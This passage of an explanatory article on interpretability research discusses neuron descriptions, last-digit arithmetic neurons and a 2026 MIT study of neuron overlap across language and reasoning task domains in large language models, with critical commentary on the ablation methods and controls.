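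The descriptions come from a separate system, in which a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron and the system kept the one that best helped another model predict the neuron's activations. This method favors descriptions of the text that activates a neuron, which may not reveal what the neuron does for a particular task.

An experiment on arithmetic shows that a neuron's description can miss a lot. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose RelP scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They measured this with ROC-AUC, which is 1 if the neuron's score is higher for every sum ending in the chosen digit than for any other sum.

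| Neuron | Last digit | ROC-AUC | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| L21/N10677 | 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| L28/N10436 | 7 | 0.990 | Years, in text about US presidents or history |

The second description contains a clue about arithmetic, since its examples are years ending in 7, but the first contains none. A researcher who chose neurons by reading descriptions would probably reject both.

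Searching thousands of neurons for a pattern could produce matches by chance, so they repeated the search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost no strong matches except for 2 and 5, the two numbers in that range that divide 10. This makes the last-digit pattern more convincing. However, they report no interventions on the arithmetic neurons, so the pattern has been shown only in the estimated effects.

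Reading the text that activates a neuron can improve on an automatic description. The automatic system described L17/N4140, a neuron from the subject-verb agreement circuits, as responding to words for "qualities or categories". Arora and colleagues read the text that activated it most strongly and found plural nouns in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs". This explains much better why the neuron would matter for choosing between "has" and "have". However, they already knew the task, so we would want to test their explanation on text they hadn't seen.

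### Neurons shared between tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares the sets of neurons that models use for different tasks, rather than interpreting individual neurons. In this August 2026 study, researchers at MIT tested whether language models divide their work in the same way as the human brain, which has partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people.

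They assembled 46 tasks in these four domains and tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" for arithmetic. They used only pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly.

For each task, they used attribution patching to score every neuron at the last token of the prompt, then added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs. They selected the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's neurons, which gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

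The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

If each list has 2,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 460 neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 120. Two random lists from a model with two million neurons would share about 2. So tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than we would expect by chance, while two tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of theirs. The separation between domains is therefore partial, and it weakens as the lists get longer. When the lists included 5% of neurons, the overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap between them.

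#### Testing the shared neurons

The researchers tested the neurons by ablating one task's list while the model performed a *different* task. They replaced the selected activations with those from the second task's alternative prompt, which is activation patching applied to a group. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. (Averaging the six models' separate results gives 23.5 and 2.7.)

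| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Ablating neurons on a different task from the one used to select them is a stronger test than ablating them on the same task, where we would expect an effect if the scores were at all accurate. The results show that neurons chosen for one task can affect another task in the same domain. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant across the six models.

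The size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement values. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas average values only remove information about the current prompt. The researchers compared three kinds of ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. These are the accuracy losses within each domain, in percentage points:

| Domain | Values from the alternative prompt | Average values | Zero |
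|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

All three ablation methods did more damage within a domain than outside it, but replacing activations with their average values never caused a drop of more than 8 points. The selected neurons are better described as influential than as necessary. They can mislead the model when they carry the wrong information, but the model can usually answer without the information they normally carry, perhaps because other neurons carry some of it too.

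#### What do tasks in a domain have in common?

Tasks in one domain might share neurons because they need the same kind of reasoning, or because their prompts are similar. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. The researchers therefore measured prompt similarity in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning). None of these measures recovered the four domains as well as neuron overlap did. Being in the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each measure, although the relationship was much weaker after controlling for sentence embeddings.

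These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. The scores cover only the last token before the answer, so some high-scoring neurons may help produce a particular type of answer. Many of the formal reasoning tasks have numerical answers, so neurons that help write numbers could appear on all of those tasks' lists even if the model solves them differently. Comparing tasks from different domains that require the same type of answer would help test this.

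They also ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers conclude that the separation depends on being able to solve the tasks and doesn't come from the prompts alone. This is plausible, but GPT-2 usually favoured the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair. When a model doesn't distinguish between the two prompts, there is little difference in its output for attribution patching to trace to particular neurons, so this control can't rule out the explanation based on answer types.

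The comparison with the brain also assumes that the tasks in each domain rely on the same brain network. The researchers assigned tasks to domains using what neuroscientists know about each network, but many of these tasks have not been tested in people. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* provides good evidence that some groups of tasks share influential neurons in these six models, but brain imaging would be needed to establish whether the same tasks share a network in the human brain.
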